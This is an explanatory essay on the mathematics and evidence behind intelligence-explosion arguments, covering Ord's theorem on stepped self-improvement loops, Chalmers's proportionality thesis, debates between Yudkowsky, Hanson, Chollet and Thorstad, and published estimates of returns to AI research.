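Under the growth law, any loop with p above 1 reaches infinity by a fixed date. The law describes perfectly smooth improvement, in which every gain, however small, immediately contributes to the next. In practice, an AI company has to train a new model, test it and deploy it before the model can speed up research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord concludes that, with this delay, a loop can have a true singularity only if the time each cycle takes falls towards zero quickly enough.

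### Real loops go in steps

Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough that a smooth equation describes the noise well enough, but in AI a step can last months or years.

Write Aₙ for the system's ability after n trips around the loop, and f(Aₙ) for the gain from the next trip:

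Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

The table compares the growth law (p = 2, k = 1, starting from A = 1) with a loop that follows the same rule, f(A) = A², but runs only once a year.

| Years | Smooth growth law | One trip a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2 |
| 2 | | 6 |
| 3 | | 42 |
| 4 | | 1,806 |
| 5 | | 3,263,442 |

By the time the smooth equation reaches infinity, the stepped loop has completed one cycle and doubled. After that it grows faster than any exponential, but by any date it has made only a finite number of finite gains, so their sum is finite. Larger finite gains per cycle wouldn't change this. If the loop ran daily with correspondingly smaller gains, it would stay close to the smooth curve until A was about 10, then fall behind, and A would still be finite after a year.

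### When a stepped loop has a singularity

The generation time doesn't have to stay the same, because better AI might shorten it. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord proves that:

A has a finite-time singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For a true singularity, the generation times must add up to a finite total, while the gains must add up to infinity. Infinitely many trips around the loop then finish by a fixed date and carry A past every finite level. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and if the gains have a finite total, A stays below a finite limit however many trips there are. Ord calls the condition on time the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.

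A loop can't reach a singularity if its generation times shrink too slowly, however large its gains. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within about 25 months. But the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, has no upper limit. It takes 12,367 trips to pass ten years and about 272 million to pass twenty. Only finitely many trips fit before any given date, so this loop never reaches a singularity.

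Now suppose the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The trip times are almost the same as before (the tenth takes 0.098 years instead of 0.1), but they add up to about 100.6 years. The gains keep shrinking, but their total has no upper limit, so this loop does have a singularity. A year before it, the loop has completed about 10²⁰⁰ trips and A has risen by only about 461. Each trip by then takes about 10⁻²⁰² years, which is far shorter than any physical process.

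Whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because the loop that never reaches infinity would be far more alarming to live through.

The theorem also shows that doubling times can approach zero without a singularity. In the table above, A takes a year to double at first, but in the fifth year it doubles almost eleven times, or about once every 34 days. There is no singularity because each generation still takes a year.

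### Solomonoff and Moravec

Solomonoff's self-designing chips, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on, meet both of Ord's conditions. The generation times add up to four years and the number of doublings has no limit. That neat series is a simplification, though. The original model, from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is about buying more artificial researchers:

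dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines, and k is set so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. A larger community makes computing cheaper, which makes the community grow faster.

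An R of 1 means spending enough in one year, at the starting prices, to buy machines that match the whole human community. At that rate, c becomes infinite after roughly four and a half years. A tenth of the spending delays this to 11 years, and a hundredth to about 21. Solomonoff thought that $10 million a year would be enough for the 11-year version once prices had fallen far enough. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought a hundredfold growth in those years was very likely. He said that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped working, and that the weak point in his was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. His equations also leave out the time it takes to design, build and install a machine.

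The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = e^W, where V is speed and W is knowledge. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the equations have a singularity, where speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

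Moravec then decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised to find that V = W² still produced a singularity, while V = W gave only exponential growth.

We can see why in a stepped loop where faster machines shorten each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the generation times shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, just too slowly for their total to be finite. If it is n² times as fast, they shrink as 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, and infinitely many generations take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. The loop can therefore reach a singularity without exponential growth in speed.

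### Faster than exponential, but no singularity

In the growth law, any growth faster than exponential (p > 1) leads to a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that this holds even when p is only slightly above 1. With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the singularity comes at time 1 if p is 2, at time 10 if p is 1.1, and at time 100 if p is 1.01. It comes later as p approaches 1, but disappears only when p reaches 1.

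Other smooth equations behave differently. For example:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. But the rate rises too slowly for A ever to reach infinity. A squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and the number of zeros doubles each time. This is double-exponential growth. Moravec found the same behaviour in a slightly different equation, and that squaring the logarithmic factor produces a singularity again.

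A loop might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slightly as the community grew, in proportion to log A. Ord finds this plausible, but admits that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily prevent it. In smooth equations, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow.

A wide range of stepped loops can grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity. This happens if each trip around the loop multiplies A by more than the last trip did and the generation time never falls below some minimum. Ord therefore regards this kind of growth as the default form of explosive growth.

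Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a smooth equation that includes a delay. In their model, the AI workforce depends on older software, because new software takes time to deploy, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest software. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, however high r is. In their example, r is 1.39. Without a delay, and with software that initially doubles in efficiency about every four and a half months, efficiency becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, efficiency instead eventually squares about every 6.4 months. These figures aren't a forecast, and the result doesn't cover a loop with a second kind of feedback that works instantly.

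### Floors and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI could push the generation time all the way to zero. Scaffold edits take only seconds, but the larger gains depend on training runs and on producing new chips. AI might make both much faster, but each would probably still take some minimum amount of time.

A floor on the generation time can make little difference until very late. Suppose each trip doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and every later trip is 10% shorter than the last. Without a floor, infinitely many trips would fit into ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, nothing changes for the first nine years. The loop hits the floor after 24 trips, when A has risen about 17 million-fold. By the ten-year mark, when the singularity would have occurred, the loop has completed 33 trips and A has risen about 8.6 billion-fold. A continues to double every month, which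 is only exponential growth but still multiplies A about 4,000-fold a year.

Eventually A would reach a limit too. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Physical resources set another limit, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expanding to others would be slow.

Progress might stop well before those limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data also lacks a lot of knowledge that people never put into words. An AI might also stall because of a limitation in the system that started the loop, or because it became too complicated to improve. So two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels, and neither would need to come close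 to a perfect intelligence.

Ord puts the floor and the ceiling together into a sequence that he finds plausible:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The generation time falls, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time approaches its floor. Growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
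4. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Only phase 2 looks like the start of a singularity. The sequence assumes that each trip improves A by about the same percentage. If that percentage kept rising, growth in phase 3 would still be faster than exponential, as in the table of yearly trips.

Ord uses the logistic equation as a simple model of the end of the sequence:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The term that slows growth is tiny at first, so seven doublings below the ceiling, K, A is still growing at more than 99% of its full percentage rate. At half the ceiling it is growing at half that rate, and soon afterwards it has almost stopped. In this model, the loop's growth shows very little sign of the ceiling until A is close to it.

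### How the choice of measure can create a singularity

A singularity can occur without anything impossible happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of the hours it works, and its developers reduce this by one percentage point a year. After ten years the system would make no mistakes, and its mean time between failures would be infinite.

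| Year | Hours without a mistake | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The mean time between failures has a singularity in year 10, while the percentage rises in a straight line to 100% and stops. Perfect reliability is hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 seemed to have a singularity at the edge of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates and that a different choice removed it, whereas no choice could remove the singularity at the black hole's centre.

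The choice of measure affects whether growth is faster than exponential more than it affects whether growth has a singularity. Elo, for instance, is a logarithmic measure of chess strength, so when strength grows exponentially, Elo grows linearly. But taking logarithms can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of something that grows without limit also grows without limit. Switching to a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage, can remove one.

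Ord applies this to one of the most popular measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of the computer tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people. Like the mean time between failures, it could in theory become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on such tasks, but that system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work. Ord adds that these measures track how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works, so even an infinite value probably wouldn't push the generation time towards zero.

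Software efficiency, the variable A in many models of an intelligence explosion, has a similar problem. Even if it were unlimited, today's methods might not produce a system that is good at tasks whose results nobody can check reliably.

### Why early measurements can't settle the question

The best-known attempt to date a singularity was partly a joke. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when world population would become infinite. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.* (Shendruk, 2026) explains that the date came from a curve fitted to 24 estimates of past population. On that curve, the population's doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025. The curve fitted two thousand years of history and remained accurate until the 1990s.

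The day has now passed without incident. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that von Foerster never believed the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population in check. Falling birth rates broke the trend, but the human generation time would have broken it anyway, because a population can't double in six months when pregnancy takes nine.

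The same problem applies to a self-improvement loop, because whether it has a singularity depends on its entire future course. Ord points out that strong growth in one stretch can make up for weak growth in another, or the reverse. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate keeps rising by ten points every month. Growth is then faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, even though the first few months look like the beginning of a singularity. A measured p is some evidence for an explosion if it is above 1 and against one if it is below 1, but it can't settle the matter.

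Even telling acceleration from steady exponential growth can take a long time. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need in a version of their model with a singularity and no delay. Improvements arrive at random times. The observer sees every one, and knows the starting pace and exactly how much faster improvements would come if the loop were accelerating. The table shows when this observer could tell the two apart with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

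| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decide | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer has most of a year to react if progress comes in many small steps, but finds out only when the explosion is nearly over if it comes in a few large jumps. Chance also makes the date hard to predict. When each improvement is a doubling, the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months, even for an observer who knows all the model's parameters. Real observers know much less, and their measurements of AI ability are noisy.

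Ord suggests also tracking how p changes over time and how far the generation time could fall. He thinks governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies can measure these times much more easily than they can measure intelligence.

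## Do smarter designers make proportionally smarter successors?

Most of the equations so far keep each AI researcher's ability fixed and let the number of researchers grow. Good expected ability itself to grow, with each smarter machine designing a still smarter one. Whether this can continue depends on how much a system's skill at designing AI improves as its intelligence rises.

### Chalmers's argument

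Chalmers turned Good's passage into an argument with explicit premises about three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
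4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops systems from using their ability to create others.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. He later gave the second reason less weight because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, since anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

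The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children, and a perfect simulation of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the training method and run it for longer. They have since spent years doing both with language models.

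The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can design is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that machine is also 10% better at designing machines, so it can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. Every later generation gains another 10%. The 49th machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as a human, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for AI++.

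But the gains might shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows how much the outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | Gains | Highest intelligence the series approaches (humans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.21 |
| 90% | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … | 2.65 |
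| 99% | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, … | About 17,000 |
| 100% | 10%, 10%, 10%, … | No limit |

If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, the 65th machine still passes 100 times human intelligence. If each gain is 10% smaller, no machine reaches three times human intelligence. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the thesis is slightly false, but not if it is very false. Chalmers similarly argues that the thesis needs to hold only for some class of AI systems, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

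### How good is the evidence for proportionality?

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He thinks the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. If small differences between designers produce large differences between their designs, returns might even be better than proportional.

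Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also points out that the example concerns design ability, whereas the thesis concerns intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't help, because Turing's machines didn't obviously have any design ability, and his achievements suggest that his own was far above average.

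Thorstad is right that the Turing example proves very little, but AI systems now provide better examples. In the STOP experiments, the self-editing program got better on average with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5, so a better designer made a large difference. This is only one more data point, though, and Thorstad is asking what happens many generations later.

Thorstad also thinks the burden of proof lies with believers, because the growth they predict is so extreme. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A believer could reply that Chalmers's version needs only much slower growth, since it allows decades for each stage.

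In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments "may turn largely" on the proportionality thesis and related questions. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis. Chalmers also recounted a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

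Nobody expects an explosion in which each generation of pupils becomes smarter and teaches the next one better, so teaching must differ from designing AI in some relevant way. Chalmers suggests that the limits of pupils' brains would make the gains from teaching shrink. An AI designer differs from a teacher in that it can build its successor a bigger brain, but this doesn't guarantee that the gains stay proportional.

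Chalmers has a fallback argument in case smarter designers don't make proportionally smarter successors. A machine only somewhat more intelligent than people could also be enormously faster. He imagines one that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would come close to AI++.

### The case from human evolution

Yudkowsky's argument for high returns, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws on the much longer history of human evolution. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share about 95% of their genetic material. Yet only humans have walked on the Moon. A fairly modest change in the brain seems to have led to a huge change in achievement.

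Yudkowsky's more careful argument is about why the brain grew. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours more of it only while the benefits exceed the costs. If the benefit of extra tissue had stayed the same at each size, the brain would have grown until costs and benefits balanced, and then stopped. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he takes this as evidence that the marginal returns to brain size increased over time, presumably because evolution was also improving how the brain worked.

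Evolution also achieved this without getting better at design. Mutation and selection worked in much the same way throughout, so each improvement to the brain can't have been vastly harder to find than the one before.

Another possible reading of this history is that larger brains became more valuable because rivals had them too, so the benefit came partly from outwitting them. People also had modern-sized brains for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, wrote or built a rocket. Much of the gap between us and chimpanzees may therefore come from language and culture, which build up once brains pass some threshold. Passing that threshold might be a one-off gain, and an AI system trained on human writing has already inherited much of it.

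Our ancestors did not design better brains, so the fossil record is evidence about what better brains can achieve, and only indirectly about how good they are at making still better ones. The record does make it implausible that nothing could be more intelligent than humans, since, as Chalmers says, it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the highest intelligence possible.

### Many small innovations

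The economist Robin Hanson instead attributes human success mostly to a vast number of small innovations, which spread as people copy and trade with one another. He made this case in a debate that began in late 2008 and fills much of a book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala. On this view, a very clever AI system would add to the common stock of ideas but still depend on everyone else's contributions, and it would struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

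Yudkowsky replies that people combine their intelligence badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online and were led by four chess masters. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game in three days. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes them much easier than science to learn alone.

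A better reply is to accept Hanson's account of innovation and point out that millions of AI researchers could find small improvements too, and could share them faster than people do. The result might still be an intelligence explosion, but one spread across many companies rather than a sudden lead for one project.

Later evidence partly supports both men. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a comparison of public training data and neural network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples. This looks like Hanson's accumulation of small improvements. But a few innovations have mattered far more than most. Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, points to the transformer, the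 network design behind today's language models, which began as a way to improve translation and proved useful for almost everything else.

The breakthrough also did not come from a small program that rewrote itself, the route Yudkowsky had suggested with his early idea of a seed AI. By 2017 he preferred to talk about "capability gain" in general, because Go programs had improved so quickly without anything he would call a seed AI.

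### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen proposed what he called the "complexity brake." *Lossy self-improvement* describes this as the idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen expected that human-level software would first require a detailed understanding of human thought.

That expectation hasn't held up well. Developers have trained systems that write software and prove theorems without understanding the brain or much of what goes on inside the systems themselves. Chalmers had anticipated this when he answered a similar objection from the engineer Igor Aleksander. He replied that machine learning might take a quite different route from human intelligence and needn't start from complete self-knowledge.

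Diminishing returns could still slow AI development itself. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste. Some of what makes research harder over time applies only to people. Every scientist starts out knowing nothing and has to train for longer as knowledge grows, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. Thorstad accepts that AI would cope better with a large body of knowledge, but compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder for anyone to catch.

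### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, raised two further objections in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI replied to it almost line by line.

Chollet's first objection is that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a particular set of problems, so a better brain can do only as much as its surroundings allow. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle wouldn't invent physics. He also points out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world.

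Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and this didn't stop people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. An AI system would need experience to master a new situation, but it might need three days instead of thirty years. He also thinks human geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible, because nobody has ever had a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster.

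Chollet went further and denied that general intelligence exists. He cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's reply uses a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of coin. A more general rule, from the mathematician Laplace, starts at 50% and learns from the results:

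chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) / (total flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, a method that predicts coin flips from past frequencies gives heads a chance of about two in three. It can learn the bias of any coin, but it would miss a simple pattern such as heads, tails, heads, tails, which a person would spot. No such method works on every imaginable sequence, but some work on many more of the patterns found in the real world. This seems a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, though it doesn't show how much more general such methods can become.

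### Does science progress in a straight line?

Chollet's second objection is that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools and better tools to more discoveries, yet he sees only linear progress. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had illustrated the idea with a simple model. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher gets 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

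He then considered an AI that researches AI and applies each discovery to itself. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the one before by a fixed factor. The total speed-up levels off while the value of each new discovery keeps shrinking, so progress falls towards zero. If the AI's computing power grows exponentially, it can make linear progress.

This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a field has a fixed supply of discoveries. Chollet acknowledges that progress could be exponential for a while if the supply is large enough. The model also gives every researcher the same 100 units of effort, whereas an intelligence explosion needs researchers who keep getting better.

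Human science has never had a succession of smarter designers. By Chollet's figures, the number of scientists rose about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, but their brains stayed the same. The history of science is therefore good evidence about the returns to adding researchers, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if each generation of researchers were more intelligent than the last.

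Chollet answers that human intelligence lies mostly in our books, computers and institutions, which have improved enormously. In his view, science therefore did have smarter and smarter researchers, and progress still didn't take off. Yudkowsky responds with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster and have access to computers but can't run new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, while giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. If he is even roughly right, researchers' brains limit AI research more than their tools do.

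### What has happened since

In a later interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet made a more modest claim than the title of his 2017 essay. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said it typically doesn't explode, because speeding up one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck.

Chollet has also refined his definition of intelligence. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. At the time, leading models such as GPT-4.5 and o3 scored between 0% and about 2% on ARC-2, his test of combining familiar ideas in new ways. Those models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current AI from their scores.

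Some of the older predictions have fared better than others.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (1996): a singularity by 2021 | Wrong, and he had long since abandoned it |
| Chalmers (2010): human-level AI before 2040 would be a surprise | Undecided, but it looks less safe than it did |
| Allen (2011): human-level software needs a detailed understanding of human thought | Much weaker, given what trained models can do without it |
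| Chollet (2017): AI systems are extremely specialised | Overtaken, since one model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation |
| Chollet (2017): AI won't be able to develop AI greater than itself | Undecided, since AI does much of the work but people still direct it |

More recently, El Louadi (2025) claimed in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment in self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles. But the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved across 80 rounds several months earlier, though El Louadi could fairly reply that people designed the set-up and that such programs do eventually level off. He also found no turning point in AI progress. According to Salvaggio, METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because of help from AI. That is a change of pace, though not an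 explosion.

Experts still disagree about whether growth will be explosive. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical than people at leading AI companies, who may have seen better evidence or may be more likely to believe in what they are building. The sample was small, and some participants came from workshops on self-improving AI.

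### What depends on the measure of intelligence?

No experiment can settle part of the argument over proportionality, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test. Each gain is 100%, so the returns look proportional. If we count doublings instead, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are then 100%, 50% and 33%, so the returns appear to diminish. Chalmers admits that almost any measure on which his argument works has a rescaled version on which it fails.

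The same problem affects the claim that science progresses linearly. Chollet relied on a general impression that physics progressed about as much between 1940 and 1990 as in the previous 50 years, but there is no unit of progress in physics to check this against. The problem also affects El Louadi's evidence that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while spending rose. Gains on a test capped at 100% always shrink as models approach a perfect score.

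Thorstad uses this difficulty to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results are weak evidence, because players' ratings in those games are logarithmic. The weather result is stronger evidence, because people care about a forecast's accuracy rather than the logarithm of its accuracy.

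Chalmers offers a way to argue for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". The argument requires some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. Whether the link exists is an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) allows that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work.

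Patel calls even GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't edit his videos. But he expects AI that is good at AI research to become good at most other things, because better learning methods tend to help everywhere. One of his critics objects that researchers would first need measures of general ability that a system can't exploit. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

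Researchers could test proportionality in a similar way by giving successive models the same time, money and hardware, asking each to build a successor, and comparing what the successors can do. If each model built a successor as capable as the next one in the series, and did so in less time than the model before it, the choice of scale wouldn't matter much. The comparisons so far, such as those with hyperagents and MetaRSI-v1, mostly change only the scaffold, so they don't test Good's idea.

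## Are improvements to AI getting harder to find faster than AI improves?

The argument over proportionality is hard to settle because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Software efficiency is easier to measure. If a new training method gets the same results with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Researchers can estimate r by comparing the number of doublings with the amount of research that produced them. A fully automated loop can speed up only if r is above 1.

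Most published estimates for AI are above 1, but not by much, and most of their error ranges extend below it.

### Harder ideas in other fields

The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, compares progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues note that farming and drug development show the same pattern.

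The chip result implies a high r, although people often cite it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Over those roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times (four doublings would be a 16-fold increase), so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on their successors, this loop would have accelerated strongly, but they couldn't, so companies had to keep hiring people.

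For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives an r of only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether a field's r is above or below 1.

The figure of 5 is also too high for a loop in which only labour grows. Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, as Chan and colleagues point out. If equipment stayed fixed, r would be lower.

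### Dividing one growth rate by another

If software efficiency has been growing at a fairly steady rate, the calculation is short:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

These are logarithmic growth rates, so the formula compares how often each quantity doubles. A quantity that grows ninefold a year has twice the growth rate of one that grows threefold, because growing ninefold is the same as tripling twice.

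In a worked example, Wu and colleagues base the top of the fraction on an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency triples. The bottom is the growth of everything that goes into research. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so they treat both as growing roughly threefold.

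In general, they weight each input by its share of spending, on the assumption that a sensible company spends more on the inputs that matter more. The weights make no difference here, because both inputs grew at the same rate:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This result is exactly on the threshold, so small changes to the inputs can change the answer, and the published inputs vary widely. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates of efficiency growth that Wu and colleagues list.

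| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research input doubles each year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, by a newer estimate | 3.32 | 2.10 |

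With these inputs, r could be from about 0.4 to 3.3. Research input may have jumped recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is now lower than the older data suggest.

### The published estimates

Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production*. Computer chess suits this kind of measurement because programs can play each other thousands of times to get a reliable rating. But it is also narrow and very mature, so its easy gains may be further in the past than those of modern AI.

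In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at a wider range of software. They compared recent progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in each, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden later chose a lower central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, for the Forethought model in which r falls as software approaches its limit.

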